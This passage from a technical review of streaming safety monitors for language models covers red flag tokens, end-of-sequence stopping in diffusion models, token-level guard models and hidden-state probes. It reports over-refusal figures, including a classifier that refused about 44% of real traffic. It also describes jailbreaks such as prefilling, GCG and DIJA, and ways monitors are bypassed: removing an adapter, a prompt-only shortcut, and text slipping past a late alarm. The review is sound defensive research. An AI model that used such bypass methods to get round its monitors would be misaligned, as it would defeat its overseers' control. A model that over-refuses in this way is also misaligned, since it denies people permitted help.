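| Sampling (the attacker asks up to 16 times) | Nearly perfect on all three models |
| PAIR | Very good |
| GCG | Some improvement on the original model, but not a strong defence |

Prefilling defeated the adversarially trained Llama model on most requests, because the model had learned to refuse at the start of an answer and the attack supplied a compliant start. The red flag token works without a refusal, so it did much better.

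Prefilling attacks are also relatively easy for this monitor to detect, because it scores the attacker's opening as well as the model's own text, and such openings usually repeat the harmful request. The fixed-position flag did only slightly worse than the randomly placed one on every attack except GCG, where the gap was larger. Much of the detection in these tests may therefore depend on the query rather than the unfinished answer.

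Scores on exam and science questions stayed close to those of the original models. On the harmless prompts, adversarial training lowered performance by about 4%, which the team attributes to over-refusal, while the red flag token barely lowered it. But only 40 of the 159 harmless prompts had wording similar to HarmBench's, and the other 119 came from ordinary conversations. XSTest would have been a harder test. Even a monitor that raised no false alarms on the 40 HarmBench-like prompts could still raise them on up to about 7% of such prompts.

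### Harm late in a conversation

Because each training example had one query and one answer, with the flag usually near the start, the model might have learned to detect harm only there. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues added harmful requests to the end of 50 harmless UltraChat conversations of varying length, producing some texts of nearly 2,000 tokens. The flag's probability on the harmful answers didn't decline as the conversations got longer, with or without a prefilled opening. In the conversation they show in detail, the probability stayed low while the assistant discussed a Californian climate law and rose sharply when the user asked for a bomb and the assistant complied.

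This is good evidence that the flag isn't tied to the start of a conversation, but the harm in these tests arrives all at once, in a plainly worded final request. A user who moves towards a harmful topic over many turns might never produce such a sharp rise. The combined results also cover only harmful answers, so they don't give a false alarm rate for long harmless conversations, where the monitor makes the most checks.

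### Adding the adapter back after fine-tuning

With MetaDefense, a customer who fine-tunes the model also changes the weights that judge its answers. A LoRA adapter offers a way round this, because the provider can store the red flag training separately and add it after the customer has finished. In terms of a weight matrix,

$$W = W_0 + \Delta_{\text{customer}} + n\,\Delta_{\text{flag}}$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, each $\Delta$ is a set of learned changes, and $n$ is the number of times the provider adds the adapter. The method relies on an earlier finding, known as task arithmetic, that one can often combine the effects of separate training runs by adding their weight changes. The customer never trains with $\Delta_{\text{flag}}$ in place, so the customer's data can't directly teach the model to suppress the flag.

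The team tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, using about 100 harmful examples to undo its safety training. After they added the red flag adapter, the flag still worked well at distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones across a range of thresholds. The fixed-position version did poorly, although it had nearly matched the random version under most other attacks. This may be because harmful fine-tuning mainly changes the beginning of an answer, the only part on which the fixed-position version was trained.

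Adversarial training also remained effective as an adapter, but it makes the model refuse. It has no threshold to adjust, so the provider can only choose how many times to add it. Using both adapters together gave better trade-offs between detection and false alarms.

A customer fine-tuning a model for a legitimate purpose would want the adapter to preserve the benefits of that training. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised Llama's score from 24.1% to 61.0% when answers had to match in form as well as value. Adding the red flag adapter once gave 62.2%, and adding it twice gave 59.4%. However, the attack tested was small, and the attacker hadn't prepared for the adapter. Longer fine-tuning could move the weights so far that the adapter no longer has its original effect.

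This approach requires the provider to run the model, see the token probabilities and be able to withhold text. Someone who holds the weights can remove the adapter or ignore the flag. Even GCG, which uses the weights only to search for a better prompt, weakened the link between harmful text and the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues also say that the method has many settings to tune, that what it flags as harmful depends on the training data, and that it shouldn't be the only safeguard in a critical application.

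### Making the text end instead

A red flag does nothing unless the provider acts on it. The signal could instead be the end-of-sequence token, which stops the text by itself. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used this token in diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right. A diffusion model starts with an answer of fixed length in which every position holds a mask token, meaning it is blank. The model predicts the missing tokens, fills in some of them and repeats until no blanks remain, so its partial response is a text with gaps.

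An attack called DIJA gives the model a template of harmful text with the crucial parts left blank, so a model that has learned to open its answers with a refusal has no chance to do so. The team repeated Qi and colleagues' measurement on LLaDA, an open diffusion model, and found the same weakness. The divergence between the safety-trained and base versions was high in the first steps and soon fell, whether the model filled the blanks from left to right, in order of confidence or at random.

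A2D, short for Any-Order, Any-Step Defense, changes the target of the model's ordinary training. The training program blanks out a random share of each answer, anywhere from almost none of it to all of it. If the answer is harmless, the model learns to restore the missing tokens. If it is harmful, the model learns to predict the end-of-sequence token, $e$, in every blank. With $M$ for the blank positions and $\tilde{y}$ for the text with gaps, the loss on a harmful answer is

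$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = -\sum_{i \in M}\log p_\theta(y_i = e \mid x, \tilde{y})$$

For example, given "To break into a car," followed by a mixture of words and blanks, the model should put the end-of-sequence token in each blank. The share of blanks varies, so the model trains on answers at every stage of completion. The procedure treats every blank in a harmful answer alike, even one that hides a word such as "the", although Jeung and colleagues describe the targets as harmful spans. A2D therefore learns from labels for whole answers, as the red flag token method does.

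The harmless set also includes refusals and other safe answers to harmful queries, to keep the model from ending every answer about a dangerous topic. According to the paper's appendix, the training data were 1,733 harmful and 1,288 safe examples from BeaverTails, although the main text gives a total of 30,000.

The table shows attack success before and after A2D training on 160 HarmBench requests:

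| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts with no tuning | 14.6% → 2.1% | 12.7% → 5.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| PAIR | 77.5% → 12.3% | 70.6% → 11.3% | 11.0% → 3.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5% → 16.7% | 58.3% → 22.1% | 41.5% → 9.4% |
| Prefilling | 69.6% → 1.9% | 67.7% → 3.8% | 64.0% → 0.0% |
| DIJA | 82.9% → 1.3% | 82.7% → 3.5% | 84.4% → 0.0% |

A2D almost eliminated the two attacks that put harmful text directly into the answer. It was less effective against PAIR and ReNeLLM, which disguise the request, so the model has less plainly harmful text to react to. In a more extreme test, the team supplied a nearly complete harmful answer with one sentence missing. With A2D, attack success was close to zero for all three models, while Dream filled the gap more than 60% of the time under every other training method they tried on it.

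### Why the probability works as a monitor

The end-of-sequence probability measures harm because of what the training rewards. Take all training cases with a similar query and partial text, $c$, and let $q(c)$ be the share that come from harmful answers. In those cases the target is always the end-of-sequence token. In the others it is whatever the original text contained, which is the end-of-sequence token with some probability $g(c)$. The prediction that minimises the loss is the token's overall frequency:

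$$p_\theta(e \mid c) = q(c) + \big(1 - q(c)\big)\,g(c)$$

If harmless text is unlikely to end at this point, $g(c)$ is near zero and the probability is approximately $q(c)$, the chance that the text belongs to a harmful answer. Jeung and colleagues give this approximation and describe A2D as a harm classifier inside the model. Every other token's probability is multiplied by $1 - q(c)$, so all other tokens become less likely as the chance of harm rises.

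The second term can make short, harmless answers look harmful. Diffusion models fill the unused positions after an answer with end-of-sequence tokens, so a high probability of that token at position 200 is normal if the whole answer is "okay". With $q = 0.02$ and $g = 0.95$, the model should give the token a probability of 0.95 although the text is almost certainly harmless. A monitor should therefore read a position that harmless text would rarely have ended before. The red flag token avoids this problem because it is used only to signal harm.

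However, training a model to emit a dedicated token may lower its general performance. When the A2D team used a symbol that the model had never seen instead of the end-of-sequence token, attack success with DIJA was 3.1% rather than 1.3%, and the MMLU score was 60.5% rather than 63.2%. Two ordinary words, "the" and "claim", reduced MMLU to about 55%. The team's explanation is that models already write long runs of end-of-sequence tokens in harmless contexts, so learning to write more of them disturbs little else. These results are only weak evidence against the red flag token, because its training explicitly penalises changes on harmless text.

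### Rejecting a request before the first word

At the first step of generation, every position is blank. Jeung and colleagues use the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the leftmost blank as an early test, because even a one-word answer needs a word there. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the system stops without writing anything.

With LLaDA-1.5 and a threshold of 0.9, this test made refusals about 6 times faster on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and refused 4 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions (1.6%). At 0.8, refusals were 19.3 times faster, with a modest rise in over-refusal. If a rejected request takes almost no time and every other request takes the full time, these speedups mean the test caught at least 83% of the harmful requests at 0.9 and 95% at 0.8. The test saves more time than it would with an ordinary chat model, because a diffusion model works on the whole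 fixed-length answer even when it refuses, while an ordinary chat model can refuse in one sentence.

Early rejection uses only the query, since none of the answer exists yet. It therefore shows that the probability can separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that it can detect harm midway through an answer. The paper gives individual examples of midway detection. In one, a role-play prompt about a smuggler in an enchanted forest required the model to begin with a sentence promising smuggling advice. The model wrote the sentence, the end-of-sequence probability rose sharply, and the rest of the answer stayed empty. The low success rates for prefilling and DIJA indicate that the model regularly stops in this way. Jeung and colleagues don't report how many harmful answers a threshold would catch midway, or how many harmless ones it would stop.

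Without the early test, A2D refused none of XSTest's harmless questions, but it refused many of the 70 longest harmless prompts from OR-Bench. After A2D training, the share of these prompts that LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, a difference of six prompts. Dream's share fell from 14.3% to 12.9%, and LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. A2D did at least as well on these prompts as the other safety training methods, but the original models already refused so many that the test is weak evidence of how a less cautious model would behave.

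### Telling the model not to stop

An attacker who knows that safety depends on one token can try to suppress it. A2D tested this by adding instructions to ReNeLLM prompts that asked for the longest possible answer or told the model not to write the end-of-sequence token. Attack success fell from 17.5% to 13.1% and 12.5% on LLaDA, and from 9.4% to 3.8% and 1.9% on Dream. Such instructions evidently don't help the attacker, and may even make the prompt look more suspicious. But this is a mild test, because someone who runs the model could set the token's probability to zero, and the model would then have to write something else in the blanks.

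The same training also works to some extent in ordinary chat models. Jeung and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B harmful text and trained them to predict the end-of-sequence token next:

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts with no tuning | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 0.0% |
| PAIR | 11.9% → 11.3% | 42.5% → 29.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 47.5% → 5.0% | 41.3% → 30.6% |
| Prefilling | 47.5% → 0.0% | 46.3% → 0.0% |

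Prefilling again failed completely, but the disguised requests still often got through, especially with Llama. Jeung and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't report over-refusal rates for the two models. Those rates would matter more here than for a red flag token, because a provider can loosen the flag's threshold after training, whereas a model that has learned to end its answers too readily leaves the user with an unfinished answer.

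## Separate monitors trained to score every token

The alternative to self-monitoring is a separate guard model that reads the answer while the chat model writes it. A provider can add a guard without retraining the chat model, and can retrain the guard alone when a new kind of attack appears. But most guard models were trained on complete answers, which makes them less reliable on incomplete ones. Several teams have therefore trained guards to score every token.

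### What goes wrong on unfinished text

Li and colleagues measured how much the gap reduces accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on complete answers, then ran them on every prefix of each test answer. The scores below are macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. The last column gives scores for the team's own guard, the Streaming Content Monitor.

| Size | Ordinary guard, complete answers | Ordinary guard, growing prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor, growing prefixes |
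|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

On prefixes, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter guard still caught 98.4% of harmful answers, but it also flagged 36.8% of harmless ones, even though an answer counted as harmful only once ten tokens had scored at least 0.9.

The 7-billion-parameter guard may have been reacting to the topic of the request, which is often clear from the first few words of an answer, long before it is clear whether the answer will help. In the full dataset, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers reply to harmful prompts, as do 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless ones. The guard's results are almost identical to those of a rule that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt, which would catch 98.8% of the harmful answers and flag 37.5% of the harmless ones, for a macro F1 of 78.3.

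### The Streaming Content Monitor

To train a guard on partial text, Li and colleagues needed to know which parts of an answer are harmful. Their dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They made the token labels in three steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into sentences and labels every sentence harmful or harmless.
2. The team keeps a harmful answer only if at least one of its sentences is harmful, and a harmless answer only if none is.
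3. In each harmful sentence, a program identifies the parts of speech. It labels content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful, and function words such as "the" and "of" harmless.

Labelling by part of speech marks about a third of the words in harmful answers to harmful prompts. The team also tried marking the words to which an uncensored model gave a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did, and the words that GPT-4o-mini deleted to make an answer harmless. Monitors trained on those labels reached macro F1 scores of 89.9 and 92.8, respectively, compared with 97.9 for the part-of-speech labels.

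The labels are crude. For example, the rule marks "Find" as harmful in "Find the victim's email address", although the model has written nothing harmful at that point. The monitor therefore learns to predict how the sentence will end, which may help it raise an alarm early.

The monitor has two outputs during training. One gives each token a harm score $s_t$, and the other uses the hidden state at the last token to give the whole answer a score $c$. The training loss is

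$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}$$

The first two terms are ordinary classification losses for the two outputs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The third makes the outputs agree:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c + c \cdot \max_t s_t\big)$$

If the answer score is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, this loss is $-\log 0.28$, or about 1.27. If the answer score is 0.1 and one token scores 0.9, the loss is only about 0.01. The loss therefore penalises a high answer score when no token has a high score, but hardly penalises a high token score when the answer score is low. Consistent with this, when the team removed the loss from the training of the 7-billion-parameter monitor, recall on harmful answers fell from 97.2% to 92.4% and precision rose from 97.1% to 99.0%. The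 team discards the whole-answer output after training because it is no longer needed.

In use, the monitor stops an answer once $k$ tokens have scored at or above a threshold, a rule called delay-$k$. The 7-billion-parameter version uses a threshold of 0.7 and $k = 4$. Suppose an answer turns harmful after 30 tokens, and the first tokens to score above 0.7 are 31, 33, 36 and 40. The monitor would stop the answer at token 31 with $k = 1$ and at token 40 with $k = 4$. A harmless answer with three tokens flagged by mistake would be allowed to finish with $k = 4$ but not with $k = 3$.

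As $k$ increased from 1 to 10, precision on harmful answers rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The flagged tokens needn't be next to each other and the count never resets, so longer answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If the monitor wrongly flags one token in 200, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens gets five flags on average and will probably be stopped. Requiring consecutive flags, or counting only those in a recent stretch of text, would reduce this problem.

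The monitor's macro F1 exceeded 0.95 at all three sizes, and it needed only the first 18% of a harmful answer's tokens on average. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. The improvement on prefixes is convincing because the ordinary guards were tested on the same answers. But the absolute scores probably overstate how well the monitor would do in everyday use, because the test answers also come from FineHarm. The filtering in step 2 removed about a third of the original answers, including those on which the labels for sentences and whole answers disagreed. The F1 also counts a harmful answer as caught wherever the alarm comes, so it doesn't measure whether the alarm came at the right place.

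### Qwen3Guard-Stream

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) identifies more carefully where the harm begins. Its streaming guard has separate classifiers for the query and the answer, both attached to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. The query classifier gives one verdict at the end of the user's message, and the answer classifier gives one at every token of the answer. Each labels the content safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that some services would allow it and others would not.

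To label the tokens of an unsafe answer, the team cut it off after each token and applied two tests. In the first, several language models continued the text, and a version of Qwen3Guard that reads whole answers judged the results. This test indicated harm if at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial. In the second test, a much larger Qwen model judged only the text so far, with instructions not to guess what came next. The first token at which both tests indicated harm, and every token after it, got the answer's original label.

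The first test forecasts harm, and the second looks for the point where harm begins. Forecasts alone would place that point too early, since models often produce harm when asked to continue a half-finished reply to a harmful request, even if the reply has been harmless so far. Because both tests must indicate harm, the guard learns to detect harm that has already appeared, and the forecasts mainly filter out the judge's mistakes.

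Scoring each token with limited context costs some accuracy. The figures below are average F1 scores for judging answers:

| Size | English, whole answers | English, token by token | Multilingual, whole answers | Multilingual, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 82.0 | 79.2 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

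The streaming version raises an alarm only after two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. The averages somewhat overstate the performance of both versions, because the team counted controversial answers as either safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gave the better score, while a deployed guard has to use one setting for all its traffic. Still, the loss of two to four points is much smaller than the 14 points that Li and colleagues' ordinary 7-billion-parameter guard lost.

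The team also tested whether the guard's first alarm came in the right place. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first alarm fell within that sentence in almost 86% of them. The team left out answers on which the annotators disagreed, so the test covers the clearer cases. Written-out reasoning was harder for the guard, which caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of the 569 samples that included such reasoning.

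A token-level guard also uses much less computation than repeated checks with a whole-answer guard. Suppose the whole-answer guard reprocesses the answer so far after every 32 new tokens, as in the Qwen Team's comparison. For a 1,024-token answer, it processes 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens. The token-level guard stores its intermediate results, so it processes each of the 1,024 tokens once.

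### HaloGuard 2.0 and the prompt shortcut

If nearly all harmful answers in the training data are harmful from the first word, a guard model can do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this problem in their guard, a model with 0.8 billion parameters that scores every token. They label each harmful answer with its onset, the first character of the passage that makes it unsafe. Tokens before the onset count as safe and later ones as unsafe, and the training gives extra weight to the 16 tokens on either side. But in their first set of 478,532 answers, only 2.2% of the harmful ones had any safe text before the onset, so the guard learned little from the labels about when an answer becomes harmful.

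To test the guard, they wrote 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway and the other stays safe. The guard should raise an alarm on the first and not on the second:

| Alarm raised on | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful answer (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both answers | 45.8% |
| Neither answer | 40.4% |
| Only the safe answer | 0% |

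On the harmful answers, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm. The guard gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs, which is evidence that it judged only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues also point out that it never got a pair backwards, arguing that a guard that read the answers sometimes would. That argument is weak, because an accurate reader would never get one backwards either. The guard got the other 13.9% of pairs right, which suggests that it took some notice of the answers.

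They then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers. Half of the harmful ones begin safely, and the team generated the safe and harmful parts separately so that they would know exactly where the harm starts. Each safe answer also has a harmful twin that replies to the same prompt, to keep the guard from learning to treat whole topics as safe. That apparently happened in an earlier attempt, when the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful twins. False alarms halved, but recall fell by 17 points.

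Both twins must also come from the same language model. When they came from different models, the guard's accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 88%, but its average F1 on public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned in part to recognise which model wrote the answer.

The released guard is an average of the original and the retrained copy. The average is over the weights, not the scores, so each parameter is halfway between its values in the two models:

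$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{retrained}}$$

The retrained copy reads answers better, but its scores for harmful and harmless text lie closer together, so a single threshold separates them less well. Averaging restores the spread of the scores but brings back some of the reliance on the prompt. In an earlier round of training, the equal average had a benchmark F1 of 81.0 and a recall of 47.6% on harm that begins partway through an answer, compared with 76.3 and 72.6% for the retrained copy alone. The average probably does better on benchmarks because the prompt is a useful clue there, and because an alarm anywhere in a harmful answer earns full credit.

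A provider that stops answers as they stream may therefore prefer the model with the lower benchmark score, or an average weighted towards it.

The released version of HaloGuard raised the average F1 on six English benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6, compared with 81.0 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model. HaloGuard had an advantage in this comparison because its team wrote the new training answers to correct earlier mistakes, including some on these benchmarks. The team kept the benchmark answers out of the training data. The average F1 was still 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, but this corrects only for the choice of thresholds, not for training aimed at known mistakes on the benchmarks. HaloGuard still missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones.

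### The output classifier in Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's guards cover a narrower range of harm, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Language models generate the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The output classifier gives a score at every token and stops the answer when a score exceeds a threshold, although Li and colleagues list the system among those that need complete answers.

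The classifier's target is the harmfulness of the finished output. If $l$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{BCE}(l, s_t)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is $-\log s_t$ for a harmful output and $-\log(1 - s_t)$ for a harmless one. The next-token loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, serves the same purpose as the regularising term in SafeProbing.

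Every prefix thus gets the whole output's label, as in MetaDefense. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out the same drawback, that a harmless opening gets a score near 0.5 if half of the answers that share it turn harmful. However, the classifier can't take HaloGuard's shortcut, because it reads only the output, not the prompt.

Sharma and colleagues also adapted the score to the fact that a system can't undo a stop. If $u_t$ is the classifier's raw probability at token $t$, the score during training is

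$$s_t = (1-\omega)\,u_t + \omega \max_{j \le t} u_j$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At that point the score is the maximum so far, so it cannot fall as the answer continues. A false spike at token 20 of a harmless 500-token answer then counts against the classifier at all 480 later positions, so the classifier learns to avoid isolated spikes. Training with the maximum from the start would be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would provide a training signal.

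The first version, which prioritised stopping attacks, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it unusable. A later version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Both figures are for the input and output classifiers together, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in automated tests.

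An output classifier that can't read the prompt has a different weakness. A user can ask the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and the answer then looks harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, and then looked for ways to make it cheaper:

| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | Share of real queries refused |
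|---|---|---|
| Input classifier and output-only classifier | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe on the chat model's hidden states, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the last system, the probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, which needs more computation. The whole system therefore uses roughly 1% as much computation as the chat model, according to an Anthropic estimate quoted in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

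The refusal rates aren't comparable with HaloGuard's 14.3% of harmless answers, although they are much lower. Almost nobody on a general chat service asks about nerve agents, whereas the safety benchmarks contain many harmless answers on dangerous topics. The probe flagged a higher share of harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### Text that escapes before the alarm

When a guard detects harm partway through an answer, the model has already written the tokens between the start of the harm and the alarm. Lenin and colleagues recommend that providers who can't let any of these tokens reach the user hold back a short buffer of text. If the alarm comes $d$ tokens after the harm begins and the system always withholds the latest $B$ tokens, the user sees $d - B$ harmful tokens, or none if $B$ is at least $d$. At 50 tokens per second, a buffer of 30 tokens delays the start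 of the answer by 0.6 seconds, after which the text appears at normal speed.

The stopping rule affects how large the buffer must be. Delay-$k$ with $k = 4$ lets the model write at least four flagged tokens, plus any unflagged ones between them, before stopping it. HaloGuard can stop after a single token that scores at least 0.975, and otherwise needs two in a row that score at least 0.70. Its rule is meant to catch even harmful answers of one to three tokens, which a rule based on long runs would miss.

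A slow guard also lets more text through. HaloGuard takes an average of 0.37 milliseconds per token when it processes 64 answers at the same time. Each step takes 23.7 milliseconds for all 64, so a guard that reads one token per answer at each step can keep up with a model that writes up to about 42 tokens per second. If the model wrote 50, the guard would fall another eight tokens behind every second unless the system slowed the stream or gave the guard several tokens at once.

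Flagging a harmful answer quickly doesn't help if the system fails to stop the answer. While Sharma and colleagues were testing their first version, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost every request in a field. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

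## Detectors that read the generating model's hidden states

A probe is a small classifier whose input is the hidden state that the chat model already computes at each token. It doesn't have to process the whole conversation again, as a separate guard model does. It also leaves the chat model unchanged, whereas training the model to flag its own answers changes its weights. In Anthropic's cascade, a probe chose which conversations a larger classifier should examine. Researchers have since built probes that can stop an answer without confirmation from another classifier.

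### Teaching a probe to agree with a guard model

A chat model computes its hidden states in layers, each of which takes the vectors from the layer before and changes them. Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, read one layer of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, the probe's score is

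$$z_t = w_2^\top\,\phi(W_1 h_t + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function and the layer in between has 1,024 numbers. A score above zero means that harm is more likely than not. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 21 and then levelled off, so they used layer 21. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, reached an F1 of 0.892 there, compared with 0.941 for the nonlinear one.

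The version of Qwen3Guard that reads whole answers labelled a collection of Chinese prompts and answers, about 600,000 of which were used to train the probe. This saves the cost of human annotation, but the F1 scores above measure agreement with Qwen3Guard, and the probe also learns Qwen3Guard's mistakes, including its false alarms.

### Training on the few tokens that matter

Each label covers a whole answer, while the probe has to score single tokens. Instead of copying the label onto every token, top-K pooling trains the probe only on the $K$ highest-scoring tokens in each answer. With $K = 16$, $s_t$ for the score converted to a probability and $y$ for the answer's label, the loss is

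$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \in \text{top }16} w_t\,\text{BCE}(y, s_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top }16} e^{z_j}}$$

Even among the 16, the highest-scoring tokens get the most weight. If three tokens scored 4, 1 and 0, the first would get about 94% of the weight.

On a harmful answer, the loss is low once a few tokens score high, so the opening words can keep low scores. On a harmless answer, the selected tokens are the ones closest to causing a false alarm, and training pushes their scores down. An average over all tokens would hide a single high score among hundreds of low ones. However, the probe's scores determine which tokens it trains on, so it could settle on words that merely name a dangerous topic if those words appear mostly in harmful answers.

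A language-model agent found this variant while testing 177 changes overnight. Top-K pooling raised F1 by 0.0076 on 2,000 validation examples. The agent judged every change on the same examples, so part of such a small gain may be luck. Li and Xue ran their streaming tests with an earlier probe that averaged neighbouring scores during training, so those tests don't show how top-K pooling affects false alarms in use.

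### Stopping the answer, and what it costs

The recommended rule checks every second token and takes the highest of the last ten scores. It counts the checks at which this maximum is at least 2.0, a probability of about 0.88, and stops the answer when the count reaches 20. The count never resets. If the window holds ten checks, a single false spike adds ten to the count, so two isolated spikes could stop a harmless answer.

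Checking every second token changed F1 by at most about one point compared with checking every token. Checking every fifth token lowered F1 by another two to six points, and checking one token in 100 reduced recall to between 19% and 27%. SafeProbing lost little performance when it checked only one token in 20, probably because its disclaimer depends on a longer stretch of text. The probe seems to depend more on checking tokens inside the harmful passage.

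On the Chinese data, the probe stopped about 92% of harmful answers within the first 20% of their tokens. Its F1 was 0.899 on that data and 0.750 on BeaverTails, which is in English. These figures are optimistic, because Li and Xue chose the best of about 20,000 settings for each benchmark and again treated the guard's labels as correct.

A fairer comparison used human labels for 500 harmful and 500 harmless BeaverTails answers:

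| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Added memory | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 8 MB | about 0.1 ms |
| Probe, threshold tuned for this task | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.795 | 8 MB | about 0.1 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, token by token | – | – | about 0.85 | 14–16 GB | 40–54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, whole answers | – | – | about 0.85 | 14–16 GB | 450–600 ms |

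At the default threshold, the probe flagged about 13 of the 500 harmless answers but missed two-thirds of the harmful ones. Tuning the threshold more than doubled recall, but the probe then flagged about 99 harmless answers, or 20%. Its advantage is that it needs only about 0.6 billion arithmetic operations per request, while the guards need between 1.3 and 8 trillion.

### PGuard: several layers and a memory

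Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, narrow the gap in accuracy by reading three layers and giving the detector a memory. For each token, PGuard calculates a weight $g_{t,i}$ for each layer $i$ and combines the hidden states:

$$x_t = \sum_{i=1}^{3} g_{t,i}\,h_t^{(i)}, \qquad g_{t,i} = \frac{e^{w \cdot h_t^{(i)}}}{\sum_j e^{w \cdot h_t^{(j)}}}$$

The vector $w$ is learned, so the mixture can change from one token to the next. The simplest version of PGuard classifies $x_t$ by itself. A second version also keeps moving averages of the hidden states,

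$$m_t = \alpha h_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

with several values of $\alpha$, so that some averages follow the last few tokens and others cover a longer stretch. A third uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns what to keep in memory and what to discard.

The classifier gives a probability for each of 29 kinds of harm and raises an alarm if any one of them reaches its own threshold. This lets a provider be stricter about weapons than about financial advice, but a harmless answer can trigger a false alarm in any of the 29 categories. The training labels apply to segments of text, and PGuard learns from them only at positions near the end of each segment, by which point it has seen the content the label describes.

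PGuard judges the query before the chat model starts writing, then judges the answer during generation, using a separate threshold for each stage. The GRU version starts judging the answer with the summary it used to judge the query, so a suspicious query can raise the answer's score from the first token. This may help the detector react early, but it could also encourage the shortcut that HaloGuard's developers found, in which a guard judges the prompt and largely ignores the answer.

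The F1 scores are close to those of the separate guard, but the false alarm rates are not. These results are for versions built on Qwen3 8B:

| Monitor | F1 on answers | XSTest queries flagged | OR-Bench queries flagged | XSTest answers flagged | OR-Bench answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, no memory | 0.815 | 14.6% | 16.2% | 1.9% | 12.3% |
| PGuard, GRU | 0.845 | 17.8% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 7.3% |
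| PGuard, moving averages | 0.858 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.830 | 10.5% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

F1 is averaged over eight benchmarks, and the flagged queries and answers are all harmless. Memory roughly halved the false alarms on OR-Bench answers, but even the best version flagged many times more answers than Qwen3Guard did. If anything, the comparison favored PGuard, because Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe. A harmless request also has to pass both stages. If the OR-Bench answers respond to the OR-Bench queries, the moving-average version would stop between 6.5% and 8.7% of those requests at one stage or the other.

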